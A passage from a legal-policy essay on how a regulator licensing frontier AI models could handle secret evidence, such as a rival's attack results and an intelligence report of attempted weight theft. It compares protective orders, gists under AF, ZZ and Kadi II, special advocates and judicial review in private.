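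The outside engineer is the weak point. She can ask the applicant's staff how their safeguard works, but she can't tell them how the attackers beat the rival's version, so they can't explain why the same trick might fail on theirs. She may also be hard to find, because many of the people who understand frontier safeguards work for a developer or would like to, and a small applicant may not be able to pay the few who don't.

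The rival also gains if the regulator refuses the licence. An adviser in the confidentiality ring can point this out and look for signs of selective testing, which makes the procedure much fairer than one in which only the regulator reads E. Still, E alone would be a poor ground for refusal, and the regulator would do better to try the same attack on the applicant's model.

### Gists in *AF*, *ZZ* and *Kadi*

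A protective order doesn't help much with an intelligence report if the agency won't let anyone on the developer's side read it. British and European courts have instead focused on the minimum that the affected person must know.

*Secretary of State v AF (No 3)* (2009) concerned control orders, which imposed curfews and other restrictions on people the government suspected of terrorism but did not prosecute. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a suspect must know enough about the allegations to give effective instructions to his lawyers. The government could withhold sources and much of the detail. But if it disclosed only general assertions and kept the decisive evidence secret, the hearing was unfair, however convincing that evidence was. Lord Hoffmann agreed only because the European Court of Human Rights had already decided the point, wrongly in his view. The Home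 Secretary later revoked AF's order rather than disclose more.

It is uncertain whether an AI developer could demand the same minimum. In *Bank Mellat* (2010), the Court of Appeal required a gist for an Iranian bank that the Treasury had shut out of Britain's financial markets. A year later, in *Tariq v Home Office*, the Supreme Court held that an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance and was claiming discrimination had no absolute right to a gist. Stopping a company from selling its main product looks more like the restriction in *Bank Mellat*, though a first-time applicant would have a weaker argument than a company with a product already on the market.

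*ZZ v Secretary of State* (2013) concerned a man with French and Algerian citizenship whom Britain had refused to readmit on security grounds. The Court of Justice held that the authorities must always disclose the essence of the grounds for such a decision, but may withhold the evidence behind them if disclosing it would endanger national security.

*Commission v Kadi* (2013), usually called *Kadi II*, concerns authorities that produce too little evidence. The EU had frozen the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because a United Nations committee had listed him as a supporter of terrorism. The Court of Justice found that most of the stated reasons were specific enough but that the EU authorities had produced no evidence for them. It held that at least one reason must have a sufficient factual basis. The authorities can ask a court to keep evidence from the person, and the court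 decides whether secrecy is justified and whether a summary would be enough. If they withhold the evidence from the court too, the court decides the case on what they have disclosed.

For item F, the regulator might choose between two gists:

> The government has reason to believe that someone tried to steal the model's weights.

> The government has reason to believe that in mid-May someone used a contractor's account to try to copy the model's weights.

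The developer can do little with the first gist except deny knowing about it. With the second, its security team would know which logs to check and might discover that the "theft" was their own exercise. But only about five people knew of the plan, so the thieves might infer from the second gist that one of them had talked. The distinction in *ZZ* between grounds and evidence doesn't help much here, because the two are almost identical.

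### Special advocates

A special advocate is a security-cleared lawyer who reads the secret evidence and represents the excluded person's interests, but is not that person's lawyer. She argues for more disclosure and then, in a closed hearing, challenges whatever stays secret.

Britain's Justice and Security Act 2013 extended this procedure to civil cases in the higher courts. A judge can allow it if a party would otherwise have to disclose material that would damage national security, and if the procedure serves the fair and effective administration of justice. The judge must consider ordering a summary of the material, but the summary must not damage national security. The Act preserves the right to a fair trial, so a court can still apply *AF*. The Act would cover F if a developer challenged a refusal in the High Court. It wouldn't cover E, because a rival's commercial interests aren't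 a matter of national security, and it doesn't govern the regulator's own hearing.

Most of Britain's special advocates signed a response to the government's proposals in 2011, calling closed procedures inherently unfair. Their main complaint was that after reading the secret material, they could not in practice take instructions on it from the excluded person. The rules let them ask the court for permission to put a question to that person, but the government sees the request and can object. They seldom asked, partly because the request would reveal their thinking. They also had no realistic way to call their own expert.

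The government replied that a question can reveal a secret. If the advocate asks whether the developer ran a security exercise on 14 May, the developer learns what the report is about. It also pointed out that the excluded person can tell the advocate anything he likes before she reads the material, that a court can approve later questions, and that advocates had won disclosure and sometimes cases.

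This answer is convincing for the single question about 14 May, but less so as a reason for a near-total ban, because an advocate can hide a sensitive question among harmless ones. *Charkaoui* (2007), a Supreme Court of Canada decision, describes how security-cleared lawyers for the body that reviewed the intelligence service used to question people after reading the secret file against them. An AI regulator could also have the developer list every security exercise, contractor and incident of the past year before the advocate opens F. She could then check the list for an exercise on 14 May without asking about that date.

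The government's reply doesn't address the lack of experts. A barrister skilled at testing an informer's motives may not notice that an access log is consistent with an ordinary backup. She would need a security-cleared engineer who works for neither the regulator nor the intelligence agency.

### A judge reading alone

Courts can also inspect evidence privately, with nobody there to represent the excluded party. American judges did this in *Jifry* and similar cases. This method exposes the evidence to very few people, and the judge can order more disclosure if the secrecy seems excessive.

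A judge reviewing secret evidence can't supply the other side's case, because she doesn't know what it is. The British government made inconsistent claims about a false passport in the secret evidence of two terrorism cases. This came to light in 2006 because the same special advocate happened to be acting in both. A judge who had read only one of the files would have had no reason to doubt it.

Officials may also overstate how much a judge needs secret evidence. In *Bank Mellat* in 2013, the government persuaded the Supreme Court to hold its first secret hearing so that the judges could read a closed judgment from a lower court. The bank won, and Lord Neuberger wrote afterwards that there had been no point in holding the secret hearing.

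When a party can't see the evidence, someone else could argue its side. Since 2015, the American court that authorises intelligence surveillance has been able to ask a panel of outsiders with security clearances for legal or technical help. Congress could give a court that reviews AI licences the same kind of panel and include an engineer on it.

| Method | The regulator's test (B) | The rival's results (E) | The intelligence report (F) |
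|---|---|---|---|
| Protective order or confidentiality ring | An outside expert can check every log, but can't show the questions to the applicant's engineers | Outside advisers read everything and the applicant gets a summary | Works only if the advisers have clearances and the intelligence agency agrees |
| Data room | The expert can recount the score and leave without the questions | Suits figures, but makes it harder to consult others | Needs a secure site and cleared readers |
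| Summary or gist | Lets the applicant contest the scoring rule, but probably hides a faulty target | Lets the applicant dispute relevance, but not the raw results | Lets the applicant explain the event if it gives the date and the method |
| Special advocate | Adds little without an engineer | Unnecessary if a ring is available | Can attack the report, but can hardly ask the applicant about it |
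| Judge alone | Unlikely to notice a counting error | Can check that the summary is accurate | Can check what the report supports, but hears only the government |

If the intelligence agency forbids both a useful gist and access for a cleared lawyer, only the judge is left to test F. Under *AF*, where it applies, the regulator would have to drop F if its case depended on F. Under the NRC's approach, the regulator could keep F but give it less weight. It should give F much less weight, because the developer would most likely have been the one to offer any innocent explanation, such as a security exercise.
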